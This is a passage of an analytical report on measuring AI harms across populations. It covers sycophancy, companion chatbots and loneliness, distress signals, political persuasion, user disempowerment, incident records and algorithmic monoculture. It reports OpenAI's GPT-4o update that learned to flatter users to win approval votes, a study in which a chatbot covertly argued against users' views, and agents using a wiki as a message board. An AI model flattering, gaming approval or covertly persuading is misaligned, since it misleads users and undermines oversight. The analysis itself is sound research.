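The ratings also helped cause the problem. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to its training signals, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Its A/B tests used the same kind of votes, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well in them, as Goodhart's law would predict.

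OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence was a proxy measurement or an expert's impression and the A/B test results looked good.

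This is OpenAI's own account, and it includes neither the test scores nor an estimate of how many people the update harmed. Agreeable advice can still affect what people do. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, cites an experiment in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. But it also cites evidence that people seldom adopted moral advice that came with poor reasons.

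### Companionship and loneliness

A month before the update, OpenAI had published a trial with the MIT Media Lab that measured emotional dependence on ChatGPT, one of the risks involved. In its account of the sycophancy case, OpenAI acknowledges that its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of the release process.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

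By the end of the trial, participants were on average slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so neither change is evidence that it had an effect. Holidays or the time of year could have caused both.

The random assignment does allow comparisons between versions of the chatbot and between topics. For the same amount of daily use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. People assigned personal topics ended up lonelier than those with a free choice, but less dependent. All these differences were small. They are also less reliable than a plain comparison between groups, because the researchers adjusted for daily use, which itself depended on the assigned version (4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice). Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study (Phang,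 Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). If lonely people dropped out of some groups more than others, the groups would no longer be comparable.

The trial's best-known result is a correlation between heavier daily ChatGPT use and greater loneliness at the end, less socialising, and more dependence and compulsive use. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but they didn't assign anyone to heavy use. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might well become lonelier and talk to a chatbot more. Even "heavy" use was modest in this trial. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, and the most active averaged 28. Phang and colleagues found the same association with dependence among ChatGPT users outside the trial, but that evidence is observational too. A small minority of those users accounted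 for most of the emotional conversations.

Later trials have varied the chatbot's personality or included people who didn't use a chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal workings to make it more or less friendly and personal. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults one of five versions to talk to every weekday for four weeks. A third of the participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year.

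In the first session, participants rated the versions that sought a relationship as 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than those that avoided one. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points. People with the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended and became more interested in having an AI companion in future, but their emotional and social health was no better or worse than the other group's. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term ratings developers typically use in training overestimate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run. OpenAI's A/B test was also brief, so it would have had the same weakness.

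How soon researchers measure loneliness also seems to affect what they find. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a week-long study, people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot, although loneliness also fell in the control group. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which 296 new university students each texted a fellow student they didn't know, chatted with a supportive AI friend or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only texting a person reduced loneliness. The chatbot improved students' mood after a conversation, but did no more to reduce loneliness than the journal did.

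The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a benchmark that scored messages for empathy would have ranked it above them, even though it was the human partners who made people less lonely. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, too, ChatGPT gave the most empathetic replies in text, yet people who typed were lonelier than those who used a voice mode. In the student trial, however, the people who texted each other had met briefly beforehand, as *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The UBC researchers add that students have many chances to meet people, and that a chatbot might do more for isolated older adults.

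Other results are mixed. A three-week trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), compared Replika, a popular companion app, with word games and found no overall effect on people's social lives. The 2026 review of hyper attachment describes a six-week study in which a companion designed for well-being improved students' well-being compared with students who didn't receive it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained companionship with Character.AI chatbots predicted lower well-being over about a year. However, that study didn't assign people to use or avoid the chatbots, and only 439 of its 1,182 participants returned for the second survey. These studies examined different products and different people, so they don't support a single conclusion about companion chatbots in general.

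The most recent trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), reversed the usual design by having people stop using AI. Those who stopped became less lonely than a control group and spent more time with others. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more, but the benefit didn't depend on how many minutes a day participants had said they used AI. Long-standing users may differ from newer ones in other ways, so account age may not be the reason they benefited more. Still, a company that looked only at daily minutes to decide which users to worry about could miss many of the people who would benefit most from a break.

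## From rare events per conversation to harm in a population

Experiments with users measure what a chatbot does to the people who take part. Harm across a population also depends on how many people use the chatbot and how often they bring it something risky. A simple equation combines the parts:

expected harm = number of uses × share of uses that are risky × failure rate × chance that a failure causes harm × severity of the harm

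A benchmark measures only the failure rate, and only on its own test prompts. Developers know the number of uses and can estimate the risky share from their records, but they seldom publish either in detail. Even developers usually don't know the chance that a failure causes harm, because they see the conversation but not what the user does next. Estimating that chance also requires comparing what happened with what would have happened anyway. Severity depends partly on value judgments, such as how to weigh one death against anxiety in thousands of people.

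Uncertainty about how often failures cause harm can be much larger than uncertainty about how often failures occur. Anthropic estimated Claude Opus 4.1's failure rate at between about 0.95% and 1.53%. If the chance that a failure causes harm is between one in 100 and one in 100,000, that range alone makes the estimate of harm vary by a factor of a thousand. A bigger benchmark would hardly narrow it.

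### Weighting refusal rates by real requests

The calculation for Claude 3 Haiku by Yu and colleagues, which weights the model's failures by how common such requests are in WildChat, combines the second and third terms. Besides self-harm and hate, it covers violence and sexual content:

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Printed result | Recomputed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
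| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The printed results for violence and sexual content don't follow from the inputs. For violence, 0.194 × 0.0079 is about 0.0015, and for sexual content, 0.152 × 0.0593 is about 0.0090. The paper's appendix gives the two refusal rates the other way round, 84.8% for violence and 80.6% for sexual content, which produces 0.0012 and 0.0115. The main table seems to have swapped the refusal rates and the results but left the shares of real requests in place.

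The mistake matters because the printed table makes violent content look like the most common exposure. With either set of refusal rates, sexual content is the most common, at roughly one query in 90 to 110. Even after the correction, the estimated frequencies for self-harm and sexual content differ by a factor of at least 800, although all four refusal rates lie between 80% and 98%.

The data are old, since this version of Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024. WildChat contains conversations with OpenAI's models, so the calculation pairs one company's model with another company's users. The result also measures exposure, not harm, since much of the sexual content may be fiction that adults asked for.

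Yu and colleagues converted a failure rate into an expected loss in dollars. They imagined a platform with 1,000 daily users who each send ten queries a day, or 3.65 million queries a year. About 1% of queries in WildChat used known jailbreak patterns, and GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, failed on 0.6% of jailbreak attempts involving copyright. At those rates, the platform would have about 220 failures a year. If 0.2% of these led to a payment, and a typical payment was $31,591, the expected cost would be on the order of $10,000 a year.

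Several of these inputs are weak. The 1% includes jailbreaks unrelated to copyright. The 0.2% comes from dividing the number of US copyright lawsuits by the number of takedown notices, whether or not AI was involved. The $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to the few very large awards, so the true expected cost would be higher. Copyright is also an unusually easy case because courts put a price on the damage, and no comparable prices exist for lost trust in elections.

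Yu and colleagues also applied the method to 2026 models, using scenarios in which US teenagers ask a chatbot for help with their mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. But the researchers estimated that OpenAI's platform reached 59% of the teenagers concerned and Anthropic's 3%. After weighting for reach and severity, they put the potential harm from the OpenAI model at about 14 times that from Claude. Two models with the same failure rate can therefore differ widely in potential harm when one reaches far more people. These figures rest on assumptions such as one conversation a month per teenager, and they are not counts of teenagers who came to harm.

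### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

When a product has hundreds of millions of users, even a tiny share is a large number of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. The Decoder, a technology news site, applied these shares to ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million and 560,000 people, respectively.

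These totals don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Any group of 800 million includes many people in crisis, and some of them may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell. Others may feel better after the conversation, or call a helpline because the model suggested it. To isolate the chatbot's effect, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use it. The trials on loneliness made such comparisons, but they are far too small to detect effects on rare events. At a rate of 0.15%, a trial with 2,000 participants would include about three people with signs of suicidal planning in a given week.

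The shares are uncertain. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful proportion of the real cases. When cases are rare, false alarms can make up most of the total. Suppose 1,000 of a million users are really at risk, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 people correctly and 999 incorrectly, so the measured rate would be nearly double the true one. Detectors are also likely to miss real cases, because the signs can be subtle and, as OpenAI has since written, "spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations".

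It may be tempting to multiply the 1.2 million people by a failure rate from OpenAI's tests, but OpenAI chose those test cases for their difficulty and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI does allow a comparison between its tests and real use. After it updated GPT-5 in October 2025, it estimated how far undesirable replies had fallen in both:

| Type of conversation | Failures on hard test cases, before and after | Fall on the test | Estimated fall in real use |
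|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73%, then 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23%, then 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50%, then 3% | 94% | 80% |

The test predicted the improvement well for suicide and self-harm, but overstated it for the other two. OpenAI reported how much the failure rate fell in real use but not the rate that remained, so outsiders still can't calculate how many people in crisis received a bad reply.

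The percentages are now more than a year old, and OpenAI warned at the time that they could change materially as its methods and users changed. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people now use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks, and they come from a more diverse set of countries. Multiplying the 2025 shares by today's number of users could therefore give a badly wrong estimate.

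The chance that a bad reply leads to harm also depends on protections outside the model, which can fail separately. In October 2026 the *Los Angeles Times* covered a report that ChatGPT's safeguards for suicidal teenagers had failed to alert parents (Chakarian, 2026). Courts are now considering whether ChatGPT contributed to particular injuries and deaths. OpenAI says a court has brought a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT together in one proceeding in California. A verdict could settle what happened to one person, but it wouldn't show how often such harm occurs in the wider population.

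### Persuasion and elections

For suicide, the number of people exposed is large, but the chatbot's effect on them is unknown. Experiments on political persuasion have measured the effect of a persuasive conversation very well, but it is much less certain how many voters would ever have one.

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), included three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them of a chosen position on a political issue. On average, the conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved them by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the original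 effect.

Unlike voters at home, the paid participants had agreed to discuss whatever issue the researchers assigned. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a "critical bottleneck" and say it is unclear whether people will choose to have long, demanding political conversations with AI.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested how hard it is to get people to talk to a political chatbot. They advertised on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, only 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages. In survey experiments, the chatbots were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates and real campaign advertisements. The researchers estimated that a campaign would pay $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded by chatbot, compared with $100 by video advertisement.

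In that comparison, Chen and colleagues assumed that video advertisements would keep only 1% of their measured effect in the real world, while chatbots would keep all of theirs. The 1% was the lowest estimate from 12 experts they surveyed. Using the median estimate of 14% would cut the cost of persuading a voter by video to about $7, making the chatbot far more expensive than video. However, newer models may persuade better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than skilled people.

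A company that already runs a popular chatbot could quietly instruct it to favour one side, without needing to advertise. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) simulated this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, with 3,160 registered voters in three US states who used a chatbot built for the study. For eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some voters' views of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Others used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

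The hidden campaign shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no measure of support, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, though the 1-point estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change.

Low exposure accounts for part of the difference. The researchers chose basic income because it connects to everyday talk about work and money, but after five weeks the chatbot had raised it with only a third of the people in the hidden-persuasion group. They then added economic news stories and suggested topics to the platform, but 40% of the group never encountered the subject. Among people who did receive an argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of that of the open conversation. A brief aside in a chat about something else seems much less persuasive than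 a sustained argument. An estimate of election risk based on the survey experiments would therefore have overstated both how many people receive the message and how much it persuades them.

There are still reasons for concern. Velez and colleagues kept their chatbot's instructions mild to avoid suspicion and didn't train it to persuade. A determined company could go further, though even the mild instructions made users rate the chatbot as more biased and less worth recommending. Small effects can also decide close elections. If a third of voters used such a chatbot and it changed one in 100 of their votes, the result would move by about a third of a percentage point.

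Exposure also rises near an election, when it matters most. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic data cited by Velez and colleagues. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share was above 5% on Election Day in November. Most of these users wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* likewise found that people mostly got information from Claude, not recommendations. But in judicial races, ballot measures and other contests with little publicity, people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide. A biased model might have more influence there than in a presidential race, where most voters have already made up their minds.

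None of these experiments measured votes in a real election. The survey experiments are good evidence that AI can change minds in a conversation, and the field experiment is equally good evidence that people seldom have such conversations in everyday use. A high score on a persuasion test should raise concern about an election mainly when there is also evidence that many voters will have these conversations.

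### What real conversations add

Conversation records remove some of this guesswork because users choose the topics themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. The team, which included Anthropic staff, looked for conversations that could leave users "disempowered", meaning that users might come to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their own values.

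The researchers used AI models to read the conversations, which protected users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and any with a malicious user. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a severe case of false belief, Claude might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot.

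Sharma and colleagues compared the ratings with human labels, and more than 95% were within one level of the human rating. This is a weak test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The first filter also dropped about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. The researchers say their figures give a broad picture rather than precise rates.

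Of the three kinds of distortion, false belief had the highest rate of severe potential, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all use. An average across all conversations therefore understates the risk for someone who mainly asks about their marriage.

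Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 in the sample, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In another 0.018%, users regretted something they had done, often sending a message that Claude had written for them, and some said "It wasn't me" afterwards.

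This comes much closer to measuring harm than a refusal rate does, but it still relies only on what users type. Someone who regrets a message a month later may never tell Claude, so the researchers think their figures are probably too low. The figures could also be too high, because a transcript can't show whether the partner Claude called abusive really was, or whether the user would have ended the relationship anyway. The analysis also treated every conversation separately, so it couldn't track one person's growing reliance over several months.

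User ratings would not have revealed the problem. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up votes than average. Conversations in which users seemed to have acted on a false belief also rated above average, probably because the users still believed it. Ratings fell below average only for the other kinds of actual disempowerment, where users often expressed regret. OpenAI had relied on the same kind of vote when it released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

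In the rated sample, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. Newer models may have behaved worse, or the kinds of conversations people rate may have changed. People who leave ratings are not typical users, and as models make fewer factual and coding errors, fewer people may bother to complain about them. Personal conversations would then make up more of the feedback.

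Their results cover only Claude, whose users and replies may differ from those of other chatbots. Since February 2026, Anthropic has let a few outside groups use samples of real conversations to answer their own fixed questions, so access is no longer limited to the company's staff.

### What incident reports can count

Incident records trace an injury or near miss back to the AI system involved. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news stories. Under the EU's AI Act, developers must also tell regulators about serious incidents involving their most advanced models.

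Such records are good for showing that something can happen. One well-documented case can reveal a failure that no benchmark had tested for, and investigators can trace the steps that led to it. Mandatory reports can add internal details that journalists would never see. They can also cover events in which nobody was hurt, as when OpenAI reported that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board.

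But an event enters the record only if someone notices it, connects it with AI and reports it. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend. A death like hers can look unconnected with AI until someone reads the conversations. Developers hold those conversations but may not have read them. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it was supposed to review.

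Incident records can also overstate harm. A journalist may blame a chatbot for a death that had other causes, and coverage by several outlets may make one event look like many. A legal duty to report incidents makes the records less dependent on news coverage, but the total still depends on how the law defines an incident and how hard the developer looks for them.

Even a perfect list of incidents would not give a rate without the number of uses. Ten injuries would be alarming among 10,000 users, but among 800 million they might be fewer than the product prevented. If reports double in a year, the models may have become more dangerous, but it may also be that twice as many people used them or that more families thought to check a relative's chat history. A gradual fall in junior hiring would probably never appear in incident records.

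## Effects that appear only when many people use the same systems

Total harm can be calculated by multiplying the number of uses by the average harm per use only if each use causes harm independently. People who rely on the same system may all make the same mistake about the same person, which can hurt that person far more than a single mistake would. One person's use can also change conditions for everyone else, as when AI makes papers or job applications so quick to write that there are too many to read properly. Tests of single replies can't detect either effect.

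### Five employers and one model

In a hypothetical example, five employers screen the same qualified applicants, and each wrongly rejects 10% of them. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject the same person is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. The employers then switch to one model that wrongly rejects 5%. Each employer now wrongly rejects half as many applicants, but all five reject the same people, so the chance that a qualified applicant is rejected by all of them rises to 1 in 20.

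| Per 100,000 qualified applicants | Five independent screeners | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections by each employer | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrongful rejections in total | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| People whom all five reject | 1 | 5,000 |

The number of mistakes halves, while the number of people shut out altogether rises 5,000-fold. The chance of being shut out is the product of two factors:

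P(all five reject) = P(one rejects) × P(the other four also reject, given that it does)

An audit of one employer measures only the first factor, which fell from 0.1 to 0.05. The second factor rose from 0.0001 to 1, and auditors can measure it only by comparing several employers' decisions on the same applicants.

Human screeners' mistakes overlap too, so the example makes human screening look better than it is. Suppose that all five employers reject 1% of qualified applicants because of something in their history, such as a long career gap, and that the remaining mistakes are independent. Each employer can still have an error rate of 10%, but about 1 qualified applicant in 100 is already rejected by all five. The shared model then makes total exclusion five times as common, not 5,000 times. The shared model's effect therefore depends heavily on how much people's mistakes overlapped before.

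### A better algorithm and worse hires

Employers can also lose out when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, a situation researchers call algorithmic monoculture. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field has the same variety. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that monoculture can lower the average quality of decisions even without such a disaster.

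In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value to an employer, which neither firm can see. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose accuracy is θ_H, or with an algorithm of accuracy θ_A. The two human rankings are independent, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan define social welfare as the total value of the two hires.

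Their theorem needs two conditions:

- **Preference for the first position.** Take two independent, equally accurate rankings that disagree about who is best. On average, the candidate at the top of either list must be worth more than the candidate in second place on the same list.
- **Preference for weaker competition.** The firm that hires second must do better, on average, when the firm that hired first used a less accurate ranking.

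Under these conditions, for any human accuracy θ_H there is a higher algorithm accuracy θ_A at which each firm does better using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Yet the firms would do better on average if both used human evaluators.

The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the human evaluators. If one firm uses it, the other prefers its own evaluator, because an independent opinion is worth more than the second name on a list its rival has already picked from. As the algorithm becomes more accurate, it reaches a point where the second firm does equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluator. But a firm with its own evaluator does better still if its rival also uses one, since the rival is then a weaker competitor. If both firms are using the algorithm at this point, they would therefore both gain by going back to human evaluators. If the algorithm improves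 slightly more, each firm strictly prefers it, yet both are still worse off than if they both used human evaluators.

The theorem shows that such an accuracy exists, but it doesn't show that real hiring software has it. An algorithm far more accurate than people would leave both firms better off. Whether the two conditions hold also depends on the kind of mistakes in the rankings. They always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. In the Plackett-Luce model, which is also standard, monoculture has no effect. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with 15 candidates in which a firm does better by copying its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

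The losses can be small. In one example with three candidates, welfare was about 4% lower when both firms used the algorithm. In an example with three firms, each firm's average gain fell only from about 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a different model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare". But overall welfare is a total, so it can stay almost the same while the same applicants lose every time. This result therefore doesn't remove the problem in the example of the five employers.

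### Whether different models make different mistakes

Employers can choose among products from many companies, which would protect applicants if those products made different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make different mistakes, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. They compared each pair of models only on questions both had answered wrongly, because two good models will agree on many right answers.

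When two models on the HELM leaderboard, which covered 71 models, both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two models with no publicly stated link, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

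Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people might choose the same ones. Kim and colleagues did not compare the models with people. A benchmark's answer key can also contain mistakes, which would make models that answered correctly appear to share an error. This may explain some of the most extreme cases. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000, and on one of those questions they all chose the same answer.

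Newer work shows the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market using 20 models' ratings of real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all 20 used one model, the figure would be 75%, because they would all interview the same quarter. Using different models prevented most of this exclusion, but about 20% of applicants still got no interview. Some of them may have been poor candidates whom every firm was right to reject.

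A second simulation, in which 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs and each applicant could accept only one, gave a more favourable result for monoculture. When all the firms used the same model, the people who were hired got employers they liked better on average, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. That average excludes applicants who got no job. Firms that all used one randomly chosen model were also less likely to hire the applicants whom human raters had scored highest, as the theory predicts.

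None of these studies included decisions made by employers. They show that models share mistakes and that shared mistakes could shut people out, but they don't show how many real applicants have been shut out this way. To count those applicants, researchers would need records from several employers that considered the same people.

### Sameness in writing

Sameness can also be a problem when nobody has made a mistake. Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024) describes an early experiment in which some people could use ideas from GPT-4 to write short stories. Readers found the stories written with AI ideas more creative on average, but those stories were more like one another. Scoring each story separately would have shown only the improvement in creativity.

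In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much models repeat themselves and one another. They gave 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They described 25 of the models in detail. To compare answers, they turned each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Identical answers have a similarity of 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0.

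In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Qwen, a Chinese model, wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

Whether a similarity score of 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues reported similarities between 0.1 and 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests, but noted that these were not a matched baseline. In a reanalysis, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues used a stricter comparison, pairing answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even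 with a setting meant to increase variety. Models therefore seem to repeat ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

The reanalysis also corrected the original study's best-known example, and the correction makes the models look more uniform. Jiang and colleagues had described two main groups of metaphors for time, one about rivers and one about weaving. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 of the original answers, they found that 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving. The rest used many different images, each of them rare.

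Neither study shows that models' answers are less varied than people's, and people have also compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but left them out because they suspected that AI had written most of them. The best evidence on this point is a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which Kim and colleagues cite. It found that models' answers on creative tasks were much more like one another than people's were.

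The effect on human writing also depends on how much people use these answers and how far they rewrite them. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the full text of about 2.5 million scientific papers from 2015 to 2025. Of 14,484 common words, 796 became significantly more frequent after 2022, including "underscore" and "establish", and 199 became less frequent, including "good" and "happen". Another 71 rose and then fell. "Delve" peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025, as models changed and people learned to associate the word with AI.

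About 7% of the common words that Bekkerman and colleagues tested were affected, which is a noticeable shift in three years, though they call the affected vocabulary negligible because the papers contain tens of millions of different words. They found no significant change after 2022 in how varied the papers' vocabulary was. Computer science papers increasingly follow the same order of sections, but this trend began long before ChatGPT. So far, the field evidence shows that many scientists are picking up the same words, but not that their writing has become more uniform overall.

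### Whether AI narrows science

If scientists use the same tools, they may also choose the same questions. The best-known evidence is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026), which examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. A language model read their titles and abstracts and identified 310,957 (0.75%) that used AI.

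The researchers then placed papers in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew batches of papers that used AI and batches that did not, and measured the width of the area each batch covered. The area was 4.63% narrower for the papers that used AI. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that researchers gathered around popular results without building on each other's work.

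Individual scientists had good reasons to use AI. Those who did published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. AI use was almost unrelated to a topic's popularity or funding priority, so Hao and colleagues think AI draws researchers towards subjects with plenty of data. They acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect, and that more overlap may help scientists confirm results and turn them into practical solutions.

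The 4.63% figure compares two sets of papers, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole became 4.63% narrower. If most AI papers added to other research instead of replacing it, science could still cover as much ground as before. Most of the AI in these papers was older machine learning, such as image classifiers, so the result is weaker evidence about chatbots.

A later study, *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026), also found that papers using AI concentrated on fewer topics. It analysed more than 227 million scholarly works from all fields and separated papers that used AI as a research method from those that only mentioned it. Both studies used OpenAlex, a database of publications, so any flaws in how it labels topics could affect both results.

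Bekkerman and colleagues, however, studied whole fields since the arrival of ChatGPT and found no change in the diversity of topics in physics and mathematics. In computer science, topic diversity had been falling since well before 2022, and if anything the decline has slowed. Diversity in biomedical research seemed to fall steeply after 2022, but the measure was affected by the format of papers as well as their subject, and much of the fall came from standard passages about licences and authors' roles that journals had begun to add. Once the researchers removed 105 stock phrases, the trend was much closer to flat.

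Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, found signs that research was broadening. They followed 775,323 scientists, mainly in biomedical fields. Between 2022 and 2025, the average number of fields in which a scientist published rose from 2.3 to 2.8, and the share who entered a new field in a given year rose from 30.4% to 35.5%. Papers also became more evenly spread across topics, as did scientists who left their main field. This suggests that scientists were not all moving into the same few new fields, which would have narrowed research overall.

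Authors whose writing showed more signs of AI explored more, but they had also done so before 2022. Zheng and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the change. Still, their results count against the idea that language models have already narrowed biomedical research. Papers that use AI as a method may be narrower than others while the field as a whole grows broader.

If AI systems start choosing research questions, science could explore a narrower range of ideas. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) had AI agents produce 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas, starting from small sets of published papers. They asked the agents for novel ideas, but the results were 7.5% less spread out than human papers in the same areas. The ideas also stayed closer to the starting papers than later human research did. They were more concentrated than the human papers in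 11 of 12 fields, with mathematics the exception. These are laboratory results, however. In practice, scientists would choose among such ideas and change them, and the study compared raw proposals with published work.

### When writing is cheaper than reading

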